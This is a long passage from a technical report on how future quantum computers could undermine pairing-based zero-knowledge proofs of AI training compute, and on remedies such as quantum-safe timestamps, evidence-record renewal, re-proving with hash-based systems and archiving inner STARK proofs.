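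Aaronson, quoted by Valsorda, replies that this is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. Shor's algorithm needs working error correction, just as a bomb needs a critical mass. Project Eleven similarly argues that developers have concentrated on the conditions that would make qubits easy to add. This is a convincing argument that factoring records are a poor measure of progress and that their absence doesn't show the machine is far away. But physicists in 1943 could calculate what would happen at critical mass from measured properties of uranium. It is less certain that all the parts of a large quantum computer will work together, and Project Eleven concedes that there are engineering unknowns in going from today's demonstrations to thousands of qubits running for days or weeks.

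Each type of hardware has its own obstacle to scaling up. Bill Coish of McGill University, a respondent to the 2025 survey, named photon loss in photonic machines, the quality of connections between superconducting chips, and the slowness of neutral atoms. But he considered these mainly engineering problems and expected somebody to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. In the 2024 survey, one respondent called the gap "enormous" and put the odds of a break within ten years near zero, but expected that progress could speed up very suddenly at some point. Another said that few engineering projects have ever overcome difficulties on this scale.

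A more serious sceptical argument is that quantum computers may have sources of error that nobody has seen yet. Gidney points out that an experiment with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could hardly detect a separate source of errors at 1 in a million. In simpler experiments, which protect against only one type of error, Google's team found that the error rate stopped falling at about 1 in a million, which they attributed to high-energy events such as cosmic rays. They quickly lowered that limit to about 1 in 10 billion by changing the chip's design, but an attack with 100 billion opportunities for error would still fail at that rate. Nobody knows whether there are other sources of error at even lower rates, and in giving his 90% estimate, Gidney is judging that they probably won't be serious.

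The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise is a fundamental barrier to quantum computing, and according to Aaronson, the computer scientist Leonid Levin still regards the field as a hoax. Very few of the surveyed experts agree with them. When Mosca and Piani asked in 2024 what might delay a machine for 30 years or more, respondents worried most about ordinary technical difficulty and much less about new physics.

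Funding could also run out. Klaus Mølmer of the University of Copenhagen suggested in the same survey that once everyone has switched to quantum-safe cryptography, sponsors will have little reason to build a factoring machine and will prefer simulators badly suited to factoring. According to Aaronson, the companies racing to build quantum computers regard a CRQC as inevitable, even if people only want to simulate materials and chemistry. The companies' view seems more plausible for large general-purpose machines, which could both simulate and factor, but Mølmer may be right that a CRQC would take longer without a code-breaking motive.

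The US Government Accountability Office suggested in June 2025 that a code-breaking quantum computer was 10 to 20 years away, according to *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report*, which disagrees with that estimate. Even on this late official estimate, which runs from 2035 to 2045, a break could come well within the life of a legal record.

### Cheaper attacks and missing circuits

Much of the recent alarm comes from papers that lowered the number of qubits an attack needs. These papers did not improve any quantum computer, so a twentyfold cut in the requirement is not a twentyfold improvement in hardware.

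A lower qubit requirement brings the date forward by an amount that depends on how fast the hardware grows. If qubit counts double every year, a twentyfold cut in the requirement moves the date forward by a little over four years. If they double every 2.5 years, it moves the date forward by almost eleven. The effect may be much smaller if the bottleneck is reliable control of the whole machine. The requirement also can't keep falling at this rate forever, because the attack needs a minimum number of logical qubits to hold the numbers it works on.

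Public knowledge of the target may be out of date, because some researchers have started to withhold details. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits, and *Two Clocks*, a post by Arqit, which sells quantum-safe encryption, says the low neutral-atom estimate also left out key details. Aaronson compares this with 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the result to the military instead of a journal. He expects researchers to stop publishing detailed attack estimates at some point, and says they may already have stopped.

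Valsorda finds the secrecy around the Google circuits odd, because others would certainly rediscover and improve them before anyone had a machine to run them on. Schrottenloher proved him right in this case by publishing open circuits within three months. A commenter on Aaronson's blog adds that an organisation able to build the machine could surely work out the algorithm too. Withholding circuits therefore probably does little to slow an attacker, but it makes forecasting harder for everyone else. The published record is best read as an upper limit on what an attack needs. Forecasters also have to allow for secret hardware, because most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research in the 2025 survey thought it could shift the date by two years or more.

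### An illustrative curve for the break date

A regulator who must decide about a 2027 proof needs probabilities for particular dates, and the survey can supply rough ones. Halfway between its low and high averages, the chance of a CRQC is 38.5% within 10 years and 60.5% within 15. A simple curve through both points, counted from the start of 2026, is

P(t) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−(t/14.1)^1.7)),

where t is the number of years. The factor 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that nobody ever builds the machine, which is an assumption, though one that fits the 30-year answers fairly well. The exponent 1.7 makes a break more likely in each successive year at first. On this curve the chance reaches 50% in the middle of 2038.

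The same curve can represent the early and late views if it is stretched to reach 50% in a different year for each. The early version reaches 50% in 2033, the date in Project Eleven's middle scenario, and the late version in 2052, the central date of Gershteyn and Alber's hardware model.

| Chance of a break within | Early view (50% by 2033) | Survey (50% by 2038) | Late view (50% by 2052) |
|---|---|---|---|
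| 5 years (start of 2031) | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 10 years (start of 2036) | 70% | 38% | 13% |
| 20 years (start of 2046) | 89% | 75% | 36% |
| 30 years (start of 2056) | 90% | 88% | 58% |

These numbers are all rough. The 14% at five years may be somewhat too high, since it matches the high average in the 2024 survey, and the hardware model itself gives far less than 13% at ten years. Assuming even odds by 2029, the date from Aaronson's contacts, would raise the five-year chance to about 77%, but none of those contacts is on record with such odds. The curve is also for a machine that can break RSA, and pairing-based proofs could probably be broken a little earlier.

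The forecasts differ most over the next ten years, with the chance of a quantum computer that could forge these proofs ranging from 13% to 70%. The difference matters for users like the bank in Scaramuzza and colleagues' worked example, which relied on a KZG-based proof for 5 to 10 years. Relying on the proof for the full ten years is hard to justify if the chance by then is 38%, as in the survey.

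The choice of forecast makes less difference to the decision for longer-lived claims. If the developer makes its proof in January 2027 and a court may still examine it 15 years later, the chance of a break by then is 64% on the survey curve, 87% on the early one and 27% on the late one. Even a regulator who agrees with the sceptics would face about a one-in-four risk that the proof no longer counts as evidence on its own when the court needs it.

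## Dating a proof before the break

The 64% risk to a proof that a court examines after 15 years applies only if nobody can tell how old the proof is. A developer can remove most of that risk by having other people record that the proof exists soon after the developer makes it. Their record must last as long as anyone relies on the proof, and it must not depend on the mathematics that a quantum computer would break.

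### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, one of the two researchers behind the expert survey, also devised the best-known rule for deciding when to replace encryption. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) writes that an organisation should worry if x + y > z, where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it will take to switch to quantum-safe encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The organisation will still be sending messages under the old encryption in year y. Eavesdroppers can store those messages, and some of them will have to stay secret beyond year z.

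For proofs, x becomes the required life and y the number of years for which a regulator goes on accepting pairing-based proofs. A single undated proof is safe only if

date of the proof + required life < break date.

If someone can show that the proof existed before the break, the required life drops out of the condition:

date of the timestamp < break date.

A *timestamp* here means any evidence that a file existed by a certain date. Timestamps don't protect secrets, because an eavesdropper who can decrypt an old message can read it no matter when the sender wrote it.

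Suppose that in January 2027 the developer makes a proof with a required life of 20 years, and that nobody can forge such proofs until January 2033. Without a timestamp, the proof is good evidence for six years and worthless for the other 14. A timestamp from January 2027 that people still trust makes it good evidence for all 20. Even a judge in 2046 can rely on it, because nobody could have forged it in 2027.

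Nobody knows the break date in advance. On the survey-based curve, the chance of a break is 77% before January 2047 but about 1% before January 2027. A timestamp removes roughly the difference between these risks, provided the developer gets it promptly. If the break came in 2033, an honest proof from 2027 that was first timestamped in 2034 would be no better than an undated one.

### Timestamps that nobody can back-date

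The simplest way to date a file is to leave a copy with a trusted keeper. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, call this a "digital safety-deposit box" and list its faults. The keeper can read the file, must store it, and may damage or lose it. The keeper can also conspire with the client to claim a false date.

If the client sends only a hash of the file, the timestamping service learns nothing about the contents and has little to store. To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta link the timestamps in a chain. The service numbers each request and issues a certificate for it. The certificate contains the client's hash, the time, and linking data, which consist of the previous request's details and a hash of that request's linking data. Each certificate therefore depends on every earlier one.

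Suppose the developer bribes the service in 2034 to insert a forged proof into the chain just after request 5,000, which dates from March 2027. Certificate 5,001 would then have to contain the hash of the forged proof. But another client has had a certificate 5,001 with different contents in its files for seven years. To make the forgery match that certificate, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which no known quantum algorithm makes feasible.

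The service and the developer could still invent an alternative chain, long enough that a suspicious challenger gives up before reaching a certificate from a client who wasn't part of the plot. To prevent this, the service can publish part of the chain where many people will keep it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggests combining all the day's hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries will preserve on microfilm. With a million files in the tree, each client needs to keep only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to show that its file belongs under the printed root. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Surety's hash in the *New York Times*.

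A public online log can serve the same purpose. The operator adds hashes to the end of a list, and anyone can copy the list and check that the operator never changes earlier entries. Bitcoin's ledger is one option. Quantum computers could forge the signatures on its payments, but Babbush and colleagues argue that they pose no credible threat to its *proof of work*, the large amount of computation that makes old entries hard to rewrite. A hash in an old Bitcoin block could therefore still date a proof after the break, as long as people keep copies of the ledger. Ethereum is less suitable because its history depends on elliptic-curve signatures from participants called validators. An attacker who broke the keys of more than half of the validators could rewrite a long stretch of that history.

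Haber and Stornetta also describe a method that needs no central service. The hash of the file determines which members of a large pool must sign and date it, so a cheat cannot choose friends as witnesses. If half the pool is corrupt and the method requires 80 signatures, the cheat has to try about 2^80 different files before the hash selects only corrupt members. Proofs lack a further protection that Haber and Stornetta note for documents, which is that most of those files would make no sense. Anyone with a valid Groth16 proof can change its randomness to produce countless other valid proofs of the same claim, so the number of witnesses has to provide all the security.

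For an agreement between states, the best record is probably one that both sides sign. A joint inspectorate could run the verifier on the day it receives a proof and write down the result, the date and the hash. Both states would countersign this record and keep copies. A state that later disputed the date would have to explain its own signature. The inspectorate could also timestamp a numbered daily log of everything it received, as Haber and Stornetta suggest for company documents, so that a missing proof would leave a gap in the numbering.

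### Why the timestamp's signature must be quantum-safe

To make a conventional timestamp, a timestamp authority signs a short message containing a hash and a time. If the authority uses an elliptic-curve signature, the timestamp will become forgeable at about the same time as the proof it is meant to protect.

A forger in 2034 would run one quantum computation to find the setup's trapdoor and another to find the authority's signing key. An ordinary computer could then produce a false proof, hash it, add the date "15 March 2027" and sign the result. Both the proof and the timestamp would pass verification. The second computation is no harder than the first, because the usual signature curves have smaller fields than BLS12-381. An RSA signature would probably stay secure only a little longer.

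The authority should therefore use a quantum-safe signature, such as the hash-based scheme that the American standards institute NIST standardized in 2024. Haber and Stornetta point out that their chain fixes dates even without signatures, so an elliptic-curve signature does no harm if the timestamp also belongs under a root that a newspaper printed at the time, because the newspaper then establishes the date.

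### Renewing the timestamp

The hash function or signature behind a timestamp may also become weak over several decades. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is an internet standard, RFC 4998, for keeping timestamps valid in archives that must last 30 years or more. It combines a Merkle tree with a timestamp on the root and provides two kinds of renewal.

An archive uses *timestamp renewal* when a timestamp's signature is about to become unsafe or its certificate is about to expire. It hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on that hash. It doesn't need to open the archived files, so it can renew a whole tree at once.

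An archive uses *hash-tree renewal* when its hash function is becoming weak. It hashes the files again with a stronger function, together with all their old timestamps, and gets a new timestamp on the result. This takes more work because the archive needs every file.

For the proof from 2027, the record might develop as follows.

| Year | Event | What the date depends on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
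| 2027 | The archive hashes the proof and gets a timestamp | First hash function, first signature scheme |
| 2033 | Somebody can forge pairing-based proofs | No change |
| 2036 | The first signature scheme is due to retire, so the archive renews the timestamp | First hash function, second signature scheme |
| 2043 | The first hash function looks weak, so the archive renews the hash tree | Second hash function, third signature scheme |
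| 2046 | A judge checks the record | The latest timestamp must still be valid |

The judge checks that each timestamp was still secure when the archive added the next one. Only the latest timestamp has to be secure in 2046.

Haber and Stornetta proposed renewal in 1991, but their version put a new timestamp on the old certificate alone. If the old hash function fails, someone may be able to produce a different document that fits the same certificate. The new timestamp must therefore cover the document and the certificate together, a correction Bayer and colleagues made a year later.

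If the archive holds only a hash of the training records, it can keep proving how old that hash is, but it can't hash the records again with a stronger function. The developer has to do that while the old function is still secure and submit the new hash for a timestamp. If the developer later discloses the records, inspectors can check them against both hashes.

Renewal doesn't need new technology. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the documentation for part of a widely used cryptographic software library, lists functions for both kinds of renewal. It is harder to maintain an institution that will remember to use them, and a missed renewal may leave the date without valid evidence. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate records that use different hash functions and have timestamps from different authorities with different signature schemes.

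### What the timestamp should cover

Timestamping the proof string alone isn't enough. In the earlier outline of Groth16, the verifier checks that a × b = k + c × δ, where a, b and c come from the proof and k depends on the claim. The number δ is secret, so the verifier uses a point that encodes it. This point is in the *verification key*, the part of the setup needed for checking proofs.

Suppose a dishonest developer picks a = 5, b = 7 and c = 5 in 2027 and gets a timestamp on the three points. In 2034 it wants to prove a false claim for which k = 25. It publishes a verification key with δ = 2 and says this was the key in 2027. The check passes, because 5 × 7 = 35 and 25 + 5 × 2 = 35. The timestamp on the points is genuine, and the developer didn't need a quantum computer.

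To prevent this and similar tricks, the timestamp should cover seven things.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Proof | This is the string whose age may come into dispute |
| Claim | It fixes the limit, the counting rule and the commitment to the records |
| Verification key | Otherwise a cheat can later choose a key that fits an old string |
| Setup transcript | It lets others check who took part in the ceremony and that the key came from it |
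| Counting program | Inspectors can derive the key from it again and look for errors in what the developer proved |
| Verifier code | Inspectors can repeat the check exactly as it ran in 2027 |
| Salted hash of the witness | It fixes the records even if another commitment in the claim stops binding |

The claim should also include the hash of the witness. If the developer only files the hash next to the proof, the timestamp shows that a file with that hash existed, but not that the proof was made from that file. To link the two, the counting program can compute the hash from the records it checks and include it in its public output.

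Evidence Record Syntax can treat the seven files as one group. A judge can then check that they were timestamped together and that nobody has added a file or left one out. All seven are much smaller than the training records, so an inspectorate can easily keep complete copies.

### The proof behind Google's attack estimate

Babbush and colleagues relied on the date of a pairing-based proof when they published their estimate for attacking elliptic curves. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that the team wanted to let others check the estimate without giving attackers instructions.

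For the smaller of the two designs, the team claims to have a circuit that adds points on Bitcoin's curve using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The program derives these inputs from the circuit itself, which makes it hard to choose a circuit and easy tests together. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. The program also computes a hash of the secret circuit and includes it in the public output.

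The final proof is a Groth16 proof, so a machine that could run the attack could also forge the evidence for it. Babbush and colleagues call this a "practical irony", but say no such machine exists today.

Their argument works for anyone who knows that the proof existed in the spring of 2026. This is easy to establish because the team printed the proof in a paper and put the files in a public archive, and outsiders were examining them within weeks.

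The case also shows how quickly a proof can become separated from the files needed to check it. The team's paper first appeared at the end of March. By the revision of 17 April, the circuits were the same but their hashes had changed, because the team had started hashing the circuit files directly instead of a processed version. The verification key had changed too, after Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) used bugs in the program to forge a proof that passed under the old key. A reader with the hash from March and the program from April would find that they don't match. Readers can still check the old hashes against the first version of the archive, but only because the team kept it.

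The published key is only a 32-byte identifier for the program. The pairing-based key that the check uses comes with the proof software, SP1, so a complete record would have to include that key and the transcript of its setup.

Babbush and colleagues needed their proof only briefly, because Schrottenloher's open circuits soon let people count the gates themselves. A developer's proof about its training run is unlikely to become unnecessary this way, because outsiders cannot rediscover its private records.

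### If somebody has a quantum computer in secret

Suppose a state can forge pairing-based proofs from 2030, but the rest of the world doesn't find out until 2036. The break date is 2030, so a proof timestamped in 2027 is unaffected. If the state submits a false proof in 2032, the inspectorate will check it, accept it and timestamp it accurately. The rest of the world won't know until 2036 that this timestamp is too late to rule out forgery.

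Babbush and colleagues think it conceivable that people will first learn of early machines of this kind from their effects on a blockchain rather than from an announcement, but forged proofs about training might not leave even those traces. Britain kept its wartime reading of German ciphers largely secret until 1974, almost 30 years after the war ended. Quantum computers seem unlikely to stay secret that long, because several companies are competing to build them and publish much of their progress, but a few years of secrecy is plausible.

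Archives also have to renew old elliptic-curve timestamps before the real break date, allowing for a secret machine just as they would for new proofs. In this example, the state could forge both a proof and an elliptic-curve timestamp in 2031, backdate both to 2027 and submit them for renewal in 2032. The archive would then give the forgery a quantum-safe timestamp.

Once the quantum computer becomes known, the inspectorate can estimate when its owner first had it. Proofs timestamped before that date remain good evidence, but developers would have to support later ones in some other way. Without timestamps, every proof in the archive would be in doubt.

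### If a rival disputes the date

A rival state may accept that timestamps work in general but say that the developer's government controls the authority that issued a particular one. Quantum-safe signatures don't resolve that objection, because a dishonest authority can sign a false date with a secure key.

The developer's best defence is evidence already in the rival's files. If the rival's own agencies submit a hash to the same chain every day, their certificates depend on all the earlier entries, including the developer's. The rival doesn't have to know what those entries are about. Haber and Stornetta's fake-chain attack then fails because any alternative history would contradict the rival's own certificates. Countersignatures on the inspectorate's daily log would have a similar effect.

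This requires the rival to cooperate in advance, and it may refuse. If it does, the developer can still send its daily root to newspapers, archives and timestamp authorities in several countries. The rival's government might still deny the date, but it would have to claim that institutions with no common interest had conspired, which other governments would probably find hard to believe. Someone also has to keep the copies. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* says the method depends on two things, one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values.

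### If someone kept the trapdoor

A timestamp does not help if the setup was unsafe from the start. If all the participants in a 2026 ceremony secretly kept their shares of the trapdoor and pooled them, they could forge proofs immediately. The break date for that setup would be the day of the ceremony, so an accurate 2027 timestamp would not show that a proof was genuine.

A single participant can prevent this by destroying their share, so it matters who takes part when the agreement is between rivals. If inspectors from both states contribute and each side destroys its own share, each can be confident that the other doesn't have the complete trapdoor, without having to trust anyone else in the ceremony.

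If a state later says that the setup was corrupt, the setup transcript can also be used to check whether that state took part in it. If it did, it would have to argue that its own share leaked. People outside the two states have less assurance, because they can check that both states contributed but not that either destroyed its share.

### If the claim comes after the break

An old proof supports only the claim that the developer made at the time. In 2040, a court might ask about the same training run under a different counting rule that includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. The timestamped proof shows that the total was below 10^25 under the rule of 2027, but not what the total would be under the new rule. A new pairing-based proof wouldn't help, since by then anyone with the trapdoor could forge one.

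If the developer has kept the records, it can use them to answer the new question with a quantum-safe proof, and the timestamped hash of the witness shows that they are the same records as in 2027.

Haber and Stornetta made a similar point about business files. If a company routinely timestamps all its documents, it will be too late to alter them by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating. Developers could do the same with training records, including those for runs that nobody has yet asked for a proof about. Timestamping a hash costs almost nothing. A developer in 2027 can hardly guess which details would be useful to falsify for a dispute in 2040, but it could still falsify the total, because everyone already knows that the total matters.

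### A last acceptance date

A regulator that relies on timestamps needs to decide when to stop accepting new pairing-based proofs. The *last acceptance date* is the latest date that a proof's first quantum-safe timestamp may carry. One way to calculate it is

last acceptance date = planning date − secrecy margin − filing delay.

The *planning date* is when the chance of a break reaches the highest level the regulator will tolerate. If that limit is 10%, the survey-based curve puts the planning date at the start of 2030. The *secrecy margin* allows for a machine the public doesn't know about. Two years is a reasonable minimum, given the survey answers about covert research. The *filing delay* is the time between making a proof and getting its timestamp. If developers have to file within a month, the delay hardly matters, so the table omits it.

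| Forecast | 10% chance of a break (no secrecy margin) | With a two-year secrecy margin |
|---|---|---|
| Early view | spring 2028 | spring 2026, already past |
| Survey | beginning of 2030 | beginning of 2028 |
| Late view | spring 2034 | spring 2032 |

On the survey curve, a regulator that tolerates at most a 5% risk would have to stop in the summer of 2028, even with no secrecy margin.

These dates are probably somewhat too cautious. The curve is least reliable over the next few years, and a machine that could break these elliptic curves by 2028 would require extraordinary progress or a secret programme far ahead of the public ones. Some respondents may also have allowed for secret machines in their answers, in which case adding the margin counts that risk twice.

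The margin matters most for provers who might have access to a secret machine. A state, or a developer that works closely with one, might get hold of a trapdoor that a government is hiding, but a small company is unlikely to. Based on the survey forecast, it seems defensible to accept proofs from ordinary companies until the end of 2029, and from states and developers close to them until the end of 2027. The later date roughly matches the 2029 timeline that Babbush and Neven say Google has set for its own move to quantum-safe cryptography.

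How long people need a proof doesn't affect the calculation. The developer's proof from January 2027 meets even the stricter deadline, and it can remain good evidence in 2047 or 2077 if archives keep renewing its timestamp. A proof from 2032 would miss both deadlines even if people needed it for only a week, because somebody might already be able to forge such proofs when it arrived. A regulator might still accept that risk when granting a minor permission that it can easily withdraw.

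The regulator should set the date in advance and bring it forward if hardware improves faster than expected. It should not wait for a public demonstration on a small curve, which Babbush and colleagues think may come too late to serve as a warning.

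## Proving the claim again with quantum-safe cryptography

A timestamp can't help a developer whose proof reached the archive too late, or one that faces a question nobody thought to ask in 2027. Such a developer can still make a new proof of the old claim with a hash-based system, if it kept its training records (the witness) and committed to them in a way that still binds. This *re-proving* doesn't depend on the date of the original proof.

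### The procedure

For the run in the example, re-proving takes four steps:

1. In January 2027 the developer computes a salted hash of the training records and gets a timestamp on it.
2. It makes a pairing-based proof that the records behind this hash add up to less than 10^25 operations, and the regulator accepts it.
3. It stores the records, the salt and the counting program.
4. Before the break, or when somebody disputes the claim, it runs the counting program on the stored records again and makes a hash-based proof of the same statement about the same hash.

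The developer can make the hash-based proof even after quantum computers can forge pairing-based ones. Suppose somebody can forge pairing-based proofs from 2033 and a court takes up the case in 2042. A hash-based proof made in 2042 would still be good evidence, because even with a quantum computer the developer couldn't find different records that match the hash from 2027. Waiting for a dispute saves money, since most claims will never reach a court and proving will probably get cheaper. But the longer the developer waits, the more likely the records are to go missing.

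Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, a proof of training for models built from decision trees, spell out what the prover has to keep. The public part of their statement is a commitment C_D to the dataset D and a commitment C_M to the model M. The private part is D, M and two random strings, ρ and r. The proof shows that

C_D = Com(D; ρ), C_M = Com(M; r) and M = Train(D).

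The random strings hide the contents of the commitments, like the salt in a salted hash. A developer that keeps a petabyte of records but loses the 32-byte random string can't re-prove anything, because it can no longer show that the records match the commitment.

To make the new proof, the prover also has to recompute the old hash, which affects the choice of hash function. Some functions, such as Poseidon2, work directly on the numbers that a proof system uses, so a prover can check them with little computation. But elliptic-curve systems use numbers of about 256 bits, while recent hash-based systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A function of this type that suits a pairing-based prover in 2027 could therefore require a lot of computation from the hash-based prover that has to recompute it later. An ordinary function such as SHA-256 takes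 more computation to prove in 2027 but doesn't tie the commitment to one kind of prover. Babbush and colleagues hashed their secret circuit with SHA-256, so they could re-prove their claim in a quantum-safe system at any time, provided they keep the circuit file.

### A valid proof about the wrong records

Proving the claim again fails if the developer's only commitment from 2027 is pairing-based, and the new proof doesn't reveal the failure. Once a quantum computer can break that commitment, the developer in the toy example, whose run used 22 trillion tokens, can replace its true records with a set that shows only 10 trillion but gives the same commitment, 30G. It can then make a hash-based proof of the statement "I hold records that match the commitment 30G and total less than 10^25 operations".

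This statement is true, because the developer holds such records, and its proof is sound. But the developer invented the records after the break, and its 2027 run exceeded the limit. An auditor who checks only the type of proof would find a STARK and wrongly conclude that the evidence is quantum-safe.

A developer can repair a pairing-based commitment to its records if it acts before quantum computers can break pairing-based cryptography. It hashes the records, makes a pairing-based proof that the old commitment and the new hash are of the same records, and timestamps the commitment, hash and proof together. Later hash-based proofs can refer to the hash. The timestamp is essential because it shows that the proof was made before the break, after which a forger could link the old commitment to a hash of any records.

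### Proving that the old proof passes

The developer could try to do without the records by making a hash-based proof that it holds a Groth16 proof which passes the verifier from 2027. This takes far less computation than checking a training run, and the only witness it needs is the old proof.

If the developer does this after the break, the hash-based proof will be sound but will be no evidence about the training run. It shows only that the developer holds a string that the original verifier accepts, and by then anyone with the trapdoor can make such a string for a false claim.

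The developer could make and timestamp the same proof before the break, and it would be good evidence. But timestamping the original Groth16 proof would be just as good and take almost no effort. The extra proof is useful mainly for combining many old proofs into one.

A similar fault can arise when a prover combines the proofs of individual training steps into one certificate. If the certificate is hash-based but the step proofs inside it use pairings, a forger can insert a false step once quantum computers can break pairings. An auditor therefore has to check the cryptography of every layer.

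### Keeping the proof inside the wrapper

Developers more often put a hash-based proof inside a pairing-based one, and the inner proof is then worth archiving. The proof software SP1, as Babbush and colleagues describe it, records the state of a simulated processor at every cycle, cuts this record into pieces of about 4 million instructions, makes a STARK for each piece and combines the STARKs into one compressed STARK. It then wraps this hash-based proof in a pairing-based Groth16 proof. A developer that saves the compressed STARK can produce it in court after quantum computers break Groth16, even if it has lost the training records.

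With SP1, the developer would have to keep the archived STARK proof confidential. The *Security Model* documentation from Succinct, the company behind SP1, says that the individual STARKs are not zero-knowledge, so they might reveal something about the training records. The developer could show the proof only to inspectors bound to secrecy, or use a hash-based zero-knowledge system to prove that the archived STARK passes its verifier. The second option works even after the break, as long as nobody can forge the STARK itself.

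SP1's inner proofs probably do not meet that condition. Succinct also assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to find on another elliptic curve, which SP1 uses to check that a program reads from memory what it stored there. Each coordinate on this curve consists of seven 31-bit numbers, or about 217 bits. Coordinates on BN254 and BLS12-381 are longer, so a quantum computer that breaks those curves could probably break this one too. A forger might then make the simulated program read false values. Babbush and colleagues call the inner proof hash-based, which is mostly but not entirely true.

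RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model*, which covers a similar product, lists the system's two STARK provers as quantum-safe but not its Groth16 wrapper. RISC Zero aims for zero knowledge but says it has not yet written a mathematical proof that its system achieves it. The developer should archive the second STARK prover's proof, because proofs from the first reveal how long the program ran. If a counting program reads one log entry per training step, its running time could reveal roughly how many steps the training took.

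A regulator that accepts wrapped proofs could require developers to deposit a hash of the inner proof on the same day. This safeguard would take little effort, but an archived inner proof, like a timestamped one, can't be used to answer a new question about the run.

### Training proofs built so far

Most published proofs of training check each step. Many use *sumcheck*, a protocol in which the prover proves the value of a very large sum, such as an entry in a matrix product, by answering a short series of random challenges. The table lists the main systems, with those from before 2025 included for historical context. VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning cover only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

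| System | Cryptography | Scale and reported proving time | What the proof certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023, history) | Pedersen commitments | 10 million parameters; under 1 second per batch | Training steps |
| Kaizen (2024, history) | Sumcheck, applied recursively | VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters; 882 seconds per iteration | Training steps |
| ZKAudit (2024, history) | Succinct proofs of about 9 kB | MobileNet v2, an image network with 3.5 million parameters; 328 seconds per iteration | Training steps, then answers to audit questions |
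| VeriLoRA | Sumcheck with a separate commitment scheme | 3–13 billion parameters; 122–249 seconds per step | LoRA fine-tuning steps |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Merkle or vector commitments to the data | Model size not reported; 17–31 seconds per step | LoRA fine-tuning steps and rules on data use |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | Pedersen commitments on BLS12-381 | 13 billion parameters; 131 seconds for the covered operators | Measured performance of the finished model |

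The proving times are not directly comparable. The zkDL and Kaizen networks have about the same number of parameters, but zkDL needed under a second per update and Kaizen about 15 minutes. The networks have different designs, and the researchers used different hardware and batch sizes. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that the method is feasible today, but this is hard to judge without knowing the size of the model.

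Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds for their system, zkLLMPoT, by timing the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and adding up the results for one pass over 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour at this size, but the developer only has to do it once per model. zkLLMPoT tests only the finished model, so the time does not grow with the length of the training run. A developer could use it to re-prove a test score, but not a claim about training compute.

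None of the systems in the table would let a developer re-prove a large training run with quantum-safe cryptography today. A quantum computer would attack the elliptic-curve commitments and their openings, not sumcheck. When Liang and colleagues calculate the chance that a false claim passes their check, sumcheck and related steps contribute less than 2^−209 in total, while the commitments and openings add two terms of about 2^−128 each. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a designer can choose the commitment scheme largely independently of the rest of the proof. Replacing elliptic-curve commitments with hash-based ones should therefore preserve much of the work on these systems, although the teams behind the systems in the table haven't yet reported doing so at the scale of billions of parameters.

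An auditor would also have to check the commitment schemes in Kaizen and ZKAudit before relying on their proofs after the break. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes "transparent" setups, which involve no secret, as particularly appealing where people need long-term trust, but a scheme with a transparent setup can still be vulnerable to quantum computers, as Pedersen commitments are.

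Some systems leave no proof to archive. In ZKBoost, the developer and the verifier run the protocol together. Liang and colleagues say this is also true of Confidential-DPproof, an older system that took about 100 hours to certify a small model with 41,000 parameters. An inspector who took part in such a session can report the result but cannot give a third party a proof to check. If someone doubts the report years later, the developer can only run the protocol again.

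### The storage bill

The storage required for the witness depends on how much of it the developer needs. The example run trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose each step processes 15 million tokens, so training takes a million steps. Suppose also that a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, takes 16 bytes per parameter, which is enough for the weights at two levels of precision, the latest gradient and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps.

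| Record | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 100 bytes per step | 100 megabytes |
| Training data | 4 bytes per token | 60 terabytes |
| One checkpoint | 16 bytes per parameter | 1.6 terabytes |
| Checkpoints at intervals | One every 1,000 steps | 1.6 petabytes |
| Full history | One checkpoint after every step | 1.6 exabytes |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per year, storing the log, the data and the 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $33,000 a year per copy. Keeping three copies for 20 years would cost $2 million. Training the model takes about 6.25 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, which would cost $12.5 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Storing the three copies would therefore add about a sixth to the training cost, which is noticeable but not prohibitive. Keeping the full history would cost $32 million a year for a single copy.

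To prove a training step, the developer needs all the intermediate values inside it, which take up far more space than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights at 2 bytes each. The developer can't store these values for every step, so to prove a step between checkpoints, it has to repeat the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

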